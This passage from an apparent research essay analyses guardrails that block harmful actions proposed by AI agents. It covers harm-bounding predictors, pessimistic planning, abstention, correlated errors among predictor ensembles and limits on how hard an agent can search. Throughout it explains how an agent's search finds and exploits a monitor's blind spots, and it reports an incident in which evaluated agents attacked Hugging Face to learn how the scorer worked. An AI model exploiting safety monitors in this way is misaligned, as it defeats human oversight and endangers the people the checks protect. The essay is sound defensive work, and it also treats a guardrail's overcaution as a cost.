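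Finally, the predictor must find the maximum. With α at 10^-8 and the most probable theory at 50%, a formula in the paper allows up to about 69 million plausible theories, and the predictor has to search them again for every proposal. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require the set. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ × P(i\*). With the numbers above, the division multiplies that product by 100 million, so the bound will usually exceed 1 and give no information about the action.

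The guarantee also depends on what counts as harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as patients missing treatments, and another defines it as the hospital recording missed treatments. As long as the records are correct, the data fit both theories equally well. If the agent corrupts the records, later data will fit the second theory better, and under that theory hiding harm is as good as preventing it. But with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to be plausible before the first act of tampering. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block that act.

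### The cost of overcaution

With α at 10^-8, the guardrail can block an action because of a theory that the data have almost ruled out. This matters little for theories that make testable predictions. If a false theory starts out as probable as the true one and makes each observation half as probable as the true one does, it falls below the limit after 27 observations.

The greater problem is a theory that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far but predicts disaster if the hospital ever merges two waiting lists. Data about other changes cannot lower its probability relative to the true theory's, so if its prior is a thousandth of the true theory's, its posterior will be too. Once the true theory is nearly certain, the false one has a probability of about 0.1%, which is 100,000 times α. The guardrail therefore blocks the merger, so the hospital never makes the observation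 that would refute the false theory.

Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. In the hospital, for example, managers could merge two small waiting lists themselves. But this helps only with actions similar to ones that people have already taken, so it doesn't help with the agent's most original proposals.

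### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a row of ten slot-machine arms with unknown average rewards. Each arm had a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of the same form determined the rewards, and an arm's average reward was the number of positions where both lists had a 1. Each pull added normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The predictor began by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally probable.

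The bandit exploded if a single reward exceeded a limit, which the researchers set at the average reward expected from the best arm. The arms with the highest rewards were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards. An episode lasted up to 25 pulls but ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail blocked every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and setting.

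With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, while at values close to 1 it blocked few actions and the bandit often exploded. Accepting more risk increased the reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 10%, explosions eventually ended so many episodes early that the reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the posterior average, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that using the worst plausible theory works better in practice than using the average.

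The guarantee did not cover most of this range. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ at 1%, it requires α to be below about one in 100,000. If α is above about one in 1,000, the proposition guarantees nothing, because the required δ would exceed 1.

A separate test measured how often the reported maximum was at least as high as the real harm probability. The agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. At high α, the bound held much more often than the proposition requires. But for arms with a real harm probability of 50%, the reported maximum was usually too low, so the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For example, suppose that 95 of 100 actions are nearly harmless and five are dangerous. If the bound holds for all of the nearly harmless actions but only one of the dangerous ones, it still holds 96% of the time. An agent that prefers profitable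 arms will choose the dangerous ones far more often than a random test does.

The test was also easy in several respects. The true theory was always among the 1,024, the computer calculated the posterior exactly, and the agent did not search for errors in the guardrail.

### Loopholes in a learned approximation

Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for a hospital. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate it and to search for cautious theories. They acknowledge that such networks can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. One open problem they list is how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

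An approximation brings back the original selection problem. Suppose one plausible theory correctly predicts when a rule will cancel drug orders, but the network overlooks this theory for one in 10,000 harmful rules, at random. The predictor then misses the same fraction of harmful rules as the guardrail in the earlier example, where a million proposals led to a 63% probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues (2026) recommend a more conservative threshold to allow for estimation error, but this does not help if the network overlooks the only theory that predicts harm.

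Matt MacDermott, who wrote the 2024 paper with Bengio and colleagues, described it as "basically maths plus some toy experiments". He agreed that getting a predictor with a sound posterior is the hard part, and expected Bengio to agree. He said the aim is a safety case that includes proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, points out that the estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, even without unlimited data. More powerful computers could therefore make the guardrail safer. This is an advantage over methods with no correct answer to converge to. But convergence in the limit doesn't determine how many errors remain at a given time, and the agent can also use more computing power to look for them.

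### Pessimistic planning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed record of past experience. In theory, two methods from 2020 prevent model exploitation in this setting by making the model pessimistic wherever it may be wrong.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all combinations of situation and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance β of the real ones. The method alters the model so that any unknown combination leads to an inescapable state where every step earns the worst possible reward. The agent then plans in this altered model.

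If rewards lie between −R and R, and the model has the right starting situation, then for every policy

predicted total reward ≤ real total reward + 2γRβ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and β = 0.001, the model's prediction exceeds a policy's true value by at most 0.18, on a scale from −10 to 10. Like Proposition 4.5, this bound covers every option at once, so it still holds when the agent chooses the policy with the highest prediction. Ross and Bagnell's bound loosens as the chosen policy moves away from the data.

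The sooner the best policy would enter unknown territory, the more reward the agent can lose. If that policy would enter at step T, the agent can lose up to 2R × γ^T/(1 − γ) compared with it, in addition to the loss from model error. With the same numbers, that is about 7 if T is 10, but only 0.1 if T is 50. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same data can do much better in the worst case.

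*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a softer rule. It subtracts a penalty λ × u from the reward at each step, where u estimates the model's error for that situation and action. If u is never smaller than the real error, every policy's real total reward is at least as high as the penalised prediction. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 9, so an estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward for that step by 0.09. The agent may still take a few uncertain steps if the predicted reward outweighs the penalty. This makes it more useful in a game, but a hospital would not want an agent to accept an unknown risk to patients in exchange for more free slots.

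An agent can exploit both uncertainty estimates in practice, because the programs do not meet the conditions of the proofs. Kidambi and colleagues train four models and treat a combination as known if the models' predictions differ by less than a chosen amount. The agent can then exploit any error that all four models share, and it can exploit a guardrail that uses the most pessimistic of several trained models in the same way. Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the variance that their learned models predict, and call this a heuristic. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the term "error oracle" for an estimate that never understates the model's error, and building one is about as hard as knowing where the model is wrong.

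Even imperfect pessimism can help. On simulated walking and hopping robots, an agent that planned in an ordinary learned model did well at first, but on three of four robots its real performance dropped after a few hundred training steps. With MOReL, performance improved almost steadily, and the predicted reward never rose far above the real one. Part of the benefit of such methods may not come from guarding against model errors, though. MOPO trains on short simulated runs, and Sims and colleagues found that stopping such runs early can spoil training even when the model is perfect.

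Choosing how pessimistic to be is also hard. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a four-legged robot exploited the model's errors when λ was 0.5 or less and performed well at 1.0, while large penalties made it too cautious. The researchers could find the best value by testing policies under the real dynamics. A hospital could not safely do that. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data contain examples of it.

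A penalty can also fail to prevent accidents. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports high failure rates for an image-based controller trained with a soft penalty, and concludes that such a penalty is not enough to ensure safety. Without any penalty, the controller did not learn meaningful behaviour.

### Abstaining on arbitrary test cases

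Abstention failed in the chemotherapy example because the predictor did not detect that its estimate was unreliable. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a classifier can abstain reliably against an opponent who knows everything about it, if it classifies cases in large batches.

In this setting, a classifier learns from n labelled examples to label cases as, say, harmful or harmless. An opponent who knows the classifier and the whole procedure then picks n test cases. If the classifier must label every case, it has no defence, because the opponent can find one case it mislabels and repeat it. Abstaining on individual cases that look strange doesn't solve this, since the repeated case may look ordinary. The classifier has to see the whole batch before it decides where to abstain.

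Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for a rival classifier that gives the same labels to all the training examples but different labels to more than a fraction ε of the test cases.
3. If it finds one, it abstains on every case where the two disagree, and searches again among the remaining test cases.
4. It stops when no such rival remains, after at most 1/ε rounds.

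The correct classifier agrees with all the training examples, so it is always a possible rival. If the trained classifier were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test cases, the correct classifier would disagree with it on those cases, and the search would continue. This resembles the committee argument, because the algorithm works without identifying which rival is correct. Rejectron also never abstains on the training examples, so it rarely abstains on ordinary cases like them.

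The guarantee depends on d, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of errors in the test batch and the fraction of ordinary cases refused are both at most

ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ),

whatever test cases the opponent picks. With d = 10 and δ = 1%, this limit is about 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million.

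Even an opponent who fully knows the abstention rule cannot exploit it beyond these limits, but the guarantee is too weak for a guardrail. In a batch of a million proposals, a 2% limit allows 20,000 errors. If the hospital's software executes the accepted proposal with the highest payoff, it may well pick one of these errors. Developers can lower the limit on errors by accepting more refusals, but if they want less than one error per batch, the limit on refusals rises above 100%, which allows the algorithm to refuse every proposal. The batch must also be large, because the algorithm has almost nothing to compare when an agent submits a single proposal.

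The correct classifier must also belong to the permitted class, the correct labels must not change between training and testing, and the algorithm must be able to find the best-fitting classifier. The first assumption can fail by degrees. If the best permitted classifier is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below about 3.5%. The third could fail if a neural network trained to do the search misses a rival classifier, just as a learned predictor might miss a theory.

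Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found one image that a classifier misread and copied it 3,000 times, changing one pixel very slightly in each copy. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides where to abstain before seeing the test batch, had an error rate of 76.78% on the batch with these copies and 0.81% on one that mixed in capital letters. A simplified version of their own approach, which trains a network to distinguish test cases from training cases, kept both errors and refusals low at a suitable setting. Similarly, a hospital that reviewed each day's proposals together might notice hundreds of nearly identical deletions that would each look routine alone.

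Later work removes the need for a batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study cases that arrive one at a time, where an opponent can insert any number of its own. The learner is not penalized for abstaining on an inserted case. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) investigates the best possible balance between mistakes and abstentions. It reports that if the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed, then over T cases it makes at most on the order of d² × log T mistakes and abstains on about d ordinary cases.

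Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, drop the requirement that the learner knows this distribution. Their general guarantee, that errors become a vanishing share of all cases, holds only if the opponent fixes its cases in advance. They prove similar guarantees against adaptive opponents only for simpler classifiers, such as linear ones. An agent that revises its proposals after each refusal is an adaptive opponent. In this line of work, the learner also receives the correct label after every case. The hospital, though, might wait ninety days to learn whether a rule was harmful, and by then patients would already have missed their treatments.

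## Using several different predictors

Even a cautious predictor is sometimes confidently wrong. A hospital could therefore run several predictors and block a proposed action if any of them rates it as too harmful. To exploit their errors, the agent would then need a harmful action that all the predictors rate as safe.

Suppose the hospital has three predictors and each misses 1% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a harmful action is 0.01³, or one in a million. An agent with 1,000 harmful candidates then has a 0.1% chance of finding one that passes. But suppose all three predictors share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because none of them has information about the pharmacy system. All three then miss one harmful action in a thousand, and the agent's chance rises to about 63%.

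| Predictors | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth are common | Agent's chance with 1,000 candidates, if a tenth are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 66% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

A second predictor helps a great deal, but further ones make almost no difference because the predictors share some misses. Even a small overlap is enough to cause this. In this example, the misses of any two predictors have a correlation of only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

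### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers tried the same idea decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. The method was expected to be very reliable, but this depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

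Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programs were useless as a check on others. One from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

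About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. For example, when writing the test for whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that testing may catch mistakes found in only one program more easily than shared ones. If that is also true of predictors, improving each one separately would leave a higher proportion of shared mistakes.

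Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one problem and fairly short programs. They do not reject N-version programming and think a system with enough versions might still reach the required reliability.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a theory of such coincident failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the heart of their idea as the recognition that θ(x) differs between inputs, because some are harder than others. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

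P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the formula for the probability that programs fail together would have no variance term. So unless every input is equally hard, programs written with no contact between their authors still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For a guardrail, x is a harmful action and θ(x) is the probability that a separately built predictor misses it. Suppose 1% of harmful actions are hard to recognise. Each predictor misses half of these and 0.5% of the rest, or about 1% overall. One harmful action in 800 then gets past three predictors, and about one in 100,000 gets past ten. Each extra predictor helps because it has a new chance of recognising a hard action. But if the agent's search leads it to the hard actions, one in eight of its harmful proposals gets past all three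 predictors.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many predictors will probably be language models, which developers train on overlapping data with similar methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar such models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right, so the measure has to allow for chance:

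similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If two models with the same accuracy were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

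Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

In one experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The relationship was weaker, but still present, after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged. A predictor that resembles the agent may likewise miss the same dangers as the agent.

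In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about two percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

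A guardrail needs a different number, namely how often predictors are wrong at the same time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, their average vote is about as informative as that of

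n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.4 judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

The nearest evidence on predicting consequences comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and humans, because when an unlikely event happens, even excellent forecasters are all wrong in the same direction. This shared effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small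 models on rough numerical estimates and calculated that 30 answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Even if we know the exact correlation between every pair of predictors, we can't determine how often all of them miss the same action. Suppose three predictors each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful actions, and each pair shares ten misses. With the same pairwise correlations, ten actions pass all three predictors if every pair shares the same ten misses, but none does if each pair shares a different ten.

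Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this ambiguity exists for any set of three or more models and measures its size. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Researchers often model correlated errors by combining each model's own noise with a random factor shared by all of them, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does. When Chen fitted a statistical model of this kind to the pairwise correlations, it predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate.

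The question format also mattered. In Chen's multiple-choice science test, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, there were ten that none of them got right. Weak models can guess multiple-choice answers correctly by luck, which can make a group of models look more diverse than it is. The same could happen with predictors that return only "safe" or "unsafe". If one of them blocks a harmful action by luck, it may well allow a slightly different version.

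### Ensembles under optimisation

None of these test questions came from a search for errors that the models share. An agent that searches against a single predictor will mostly find mistakes specific to that predictor, and a different predictor could catch many of them. If the agent searches against all the predictors at once, any harmful action that passes is one whose harm they all missed. Experiments with reward models show both effects.

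Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. A larger model stood in for human judgement, as in the 2022 reward-model experiments, and in one condition a quarter of the training labels were wrong. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the five reward models together picked one.

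With wrong labels, picking the answer with the highest average score eventually gave worse results as the number of answers to choose from grew. Ranking answers by their lowest score, or by their average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores, prevented this decline. All three ways of combining the scores improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

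When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, this required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one reward model was used to pick the best of many answers, reward models built on a different pretrained model gave that answer a clearly lower score than those built on the same one. Ensembles whose members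 had different pretraining gave better results than ensembles whose members shared it, and both did better than a single reward model.

Some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble made them. A language model optimised for factual summaries made them too short, one optimised for summary quality made them too long, and an assistant overused stock formats. In one example, all the reward models gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

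*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, a 2018 paper on world models, trains an agent on imagined experience and draws each imagined step from a world model chosen at random from an ensemble. An error in one model then affects only some of the steps, so the agent can't rely on it. The method also uses the ensemble to decide when to stop training. The paper reports results as good as those of leading methods that don't use a world model, with a hundredth of the data. However, the method collects fresh real experience between rounds of training, which can correct errors that all the models share but isn't a safe option in a hospital.

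Later work has mainly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers resisted over-optimisation about as well as three separate reward models. This may mean the separate models were not very different. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons worked better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

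### Averages, vetoes and false alarms

Whether one correct warning is enough to block an action depends on how the guardrail combines the estimates. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the hospital's agent proposes to delete old placeholder bookings, which would stop some patients' medication.

| What the predictors know | Estimates of harm | Average | Median | Average plus one standard deviation | Highest |
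|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One has information about the pharmacy | 0.1%, 0.1%, 2.5% | 0.9%, passes | 0.1%, passes | 2.0%, blocked | 2.5%, blocked |
| None has | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.1%, passes | 0.1%, passes | 0.1%, passes | 0.1%, passes |

Averaging dilutes a single predictor's warning, and taking the median discards it, as a majority vote would. Adding a penalty for disagreement keeps the warning effective among three predictors, but if only one of twenty gave 2.5%, the penalised average would be 0.74% and the rule would pass. Using the highest estimate is the only method that keeps a single warning effective however many predictors there are, because it gives every predictor a veto. No method of combining the estimates helps if all the predictors miss the danger.

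Majority voting can do worse than a single predictor. Eckhardt and Lee give a condition for when several versions are better than one, which is needed because voting can make errors more likely on very hard actions. If each of three predictors independently misses such an action with probability 90%, at least two miss it with probability 97%, while all three miss it with probability 73%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A quiz requires choosing an answer without knowing which model is right, but a guardrail can block an action whenever any predictor flags it.

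Eisenstein and colleagues nevertheless found that taking the lowest score worked less well than their other methods. They wanted good answers on average, and one reward model that scores a good answer too low can rule it out. In a guardrail, the same kind of error can cause false alarms.

Suppose each of the hospital's three predictors blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others. If any one of them can block an action, the guardrail blocks about 14% of harmless actions, and with ten predictors it would block 40%. To keep the total at 5% with three predictors, each could block only 1.7%. That requires a higher threshold, so each would miss more harmful actions. If the predictors' scores follow bell curves, each one's miss rate would rise from 1% to about 3.2%. All three would then miss about one harmful action in 30,000 if their misses were independent. If a tenth of their misses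 were common to all three, they would miss about one in 310, compared with one in 100 for a single predictor with the same rate of false alarms.

A veto does less harm when stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Similarly, the hospital can usually keep its old schedule while a manager reviews a disputed proposal. But if the predictors disagree about most proposals, the managers will have little time to review each one.

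### What makes predictors fail on different actions

Developers can make predictors differ in several ways. The six below are listed roughly from least to most promising. This order is a judgement, because no experiment has compared them all.

| What differs | Misses it can separate | Misses that probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Chance results of one training run | Gaps and mistakes in the data |
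| Training data | Errors in one hospital's records | Dangers that appear in none of the records |
| Pretraining | Misleading associations from one pretrained model | Errors common to most public text |
| Method, such as a language model and a patient-flow simulation | Weaknesses of one way of predicting | Facts that all the methods leave out |
| Access to information, such as the pharmacy system's code | Dangers visible only to some predictors | Facts that nobody has recorded |
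| Formal checks | Violations of a rule that people have written down | Harm that the rule does not cover |

Changing only the random seed seems to provide the least protection. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Separate pretraining helped in the reward-model experiments, but the high correlations between leading models from different companies suggest that it isn't enough when developers use similar data and methods.

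Two predictors with different network architectures differ less than two that use different methods. Goel and colleagues think that alternative architectures may not be enough to make language models' mistakes more diverse, and a Go program with a different kind of network had the same weakness as the others. A simulation that counts the patients in each queue works on different principles from a language model, so it may well fail on different actions. No source here measures how much this helps.

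Predictors with access to different information can fill gaps in each other's knowledge. One that can read the pharmacy system's code can recognise the danger of deleting placeholder bookings, while ten copies of a predictor without the code may all miss it. A formal check covers less, but the agent can't get a forbidden rule past it, however much it searches.

Low correlation alone is a poor reason to add a predictor. A predictor that tossed a coin would make errors independent of the other predictors' errors, but if it had a veto, it would block half of all harmless actions. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones, and adding five of the smaller models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, so giving each a veto could cause many false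 alarms.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap code from language models has led people to experiment again with writing many versions of a program. If one language model writes every version of a safety check, the versions may well contain the same misunderstanding. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways of failing that their designs share and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

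### Measuring shared misses where the search ends up

For a guardrail, the predictors need to have few shared misses among the actions that the agent's search reaches. Call the three predictors A, B and C. For a harmful action that the agent finds, the probability s that all three miss it is

s = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A does) × P(C misses, given that A and B do).

As before, the agent's chance of getting at least one of N harmful candidates through is at most N × s. In the example at the start of this section, the three factors are 1%, 10.8% and 92.6%. Predictor C misses only 1% of harmful actions overall, but it misses almost all of those that A and B both miss. Developers should therefore judge a new predictor by its miss rate on harmful actions that the other predictors miss.

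To be 95% confident that s is below one in a million, developers would need to test about three million randomly chosen harmful actions without a single shared miss. Estimating each predictor's miss rate separately and multiplying the three rates would take far fewer tests, but this assumes that the predictors' misses are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

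A more practical approach is to train an agent against A and B, collect harmful actions that pass both, and test C on them. If C blocks all 300 of a set of 300 such actions, developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such actions. The 300 actions have to be separate discoveries, because 300 versions of one deletion rule exploit the same error and count as little more than one test. The Go results suggest that developers should then train a new agent against all three predictors together.

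Average correlations cannot safely replace this test. In an artificial experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed which answer counted as correct on up to 20% of their questions, choosing questions where a vulnerable group of judges already favoured the answer that became wrong. The average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so by the formula the ten judges seemed to be worth 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4, even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. Similarly, a hospital's predictors could have a low average correlation across all proposals while all of them miss the changes that affect one clinic.

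## Limiting how hard the agent can search

The agent's chance of getting a harmful action through is at most N × s, where N is the number of harmful candidates it can try. Adding predictors lowers s. Developers can also lower N, which may take less work than building a better predictor, but an agent can search in ways that nobody counts.

### Bits of selection

Picking the best of N candidates amounts to log₂ N bits of selection. Picking the best of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and the best of a million about 20. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so it at most doubles the risk.

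An agent can select strongly without listing any candidates. Suppose only one in a million rules that the hospital's staff came up with would free as many slots as the agent's rule. The agent's rule then represents about 20 bits of selection relative to the staff, even if it was the agent's first attempt.

Bits measure only how strong the selection is, and the risk also depends on which outcomes the selection favors. For example, twenty bits of selection for payoff add no risk if payoff is unrelated to harm.

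### How the search reaches the predictor

The most direct way for the agent to find the predictor's errors is to consult the predictor while planning, as the planners in the world-model experiments did. On Wall, CEM obtained 9,000 predicted costs before it returned a plan. Developers can prevent this by having the agent plan with its own model, so that the predictor evaluates only the actions the agent submits, but the guardrail will then refuse more of the agent's proposals.

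The agent can also submit a new proposal after each refusal. In the example with a million proposals, an agent that can keep submitting has a 63% chance of getting a harmful one through. If it may submit only three, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the probability falls to 0.03%. The hospital then usually gets no new rule, which is the right result when the agent's favourite proposals are all harmful. But the limit has to cover more than one task, because over a thousand tasks with three submissions each, the probability rises to 26%. Managers should therefore count refusals across tasks and investigate after a few.

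The guardrail can also limit how much the agent learns from each answer. Ten answers of "pass" or "refuse" have 1,024 possible combinations, so an agent that starts with no information about the predictor's errors can end up with at most 1,024 different final proposals, which is 10 bits of selection. If the guardrail instead returns each estimate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, ten answers have about 10^30 combinations, and counting them no longer gives a useful limit. This is a reason to withhold both the estimates and the explanation for a refusal. However, an agent with a nearly acceptable rule then can't tell what to fix. The hospital could give the explanation to a manager instead, who can decide whether the rule is worth repairing.

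Training on the predictor's verdicts lets this information build up over thousands of tasks. Even if the developers never penalise a refusal, rewarding the agent for each completed task teaches it to get approval, because a refused proposal completes nothing. To prevent this, the developers would have to leave out every task in which the guardrail's verdict affected the reward, or run the training tasks in a simulator without the guardrail. They can still use refusals and misses to retrain the predictor. Bengio's plan to train the agent and the guardrail as one network would deliberately let the verdicts influence the agent's training.

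An agent may also predict the guardrail's verdicts without submitting proposals. It may have read a description of the guardrail, or it may make similar mistakes because it and the predictor learned from similar data. A cap on submissions would not stop it from trying a million proposals against its own model of the predictor and submitting just one. Developers can keep the guardrail's code and past verdicts away from the agent and choose a predictor that differs from it. These measures would make the agent's model of the predictor less accurate without ruling out this kind of search. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, they seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The scorer was not a consequence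 predictor, but the incident shows that agents can direct a great deal of effort at the systems that assess them.

Finally, developers can add up to 10 bits of selection themselves by building a thousand versions of an agent and keeping the one that the guardrail refuses least, even if no version ever trained on a verdict. Hospitals have the same effect when they buy whichever agent gets the fewest refusals. It is safer to judge the versions by their real outcomes in a trial, or by a second predictor that nobody has used during development. The second predictor loses its value if the developers reuse it after every change.

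### Drawing at random from the good actions

Counting submissions limits only some of these routes. Another approach is to have the agent choose at random among the good actions instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor developed this idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and called such an agent a quantilizer.

1. The developers specify a trusted distribution of actions, for example the changes that hospital staff would make, weighted by how often they would make them.
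2. The agent ranks these actions by its own objective.
3. It keeps the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. It draws one of the remaining actions at random and executes it.

With q = 1 the agent imitates the staff, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary optimiser. A quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's main result, which is that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of following the trusted distribution. The reason is simple. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, and no action becomes likelier than that. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and h(a) is its harm probability, then

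expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

The developers don't need to know which actions are harmful, and the predictor's errors can have any shape or correlation.

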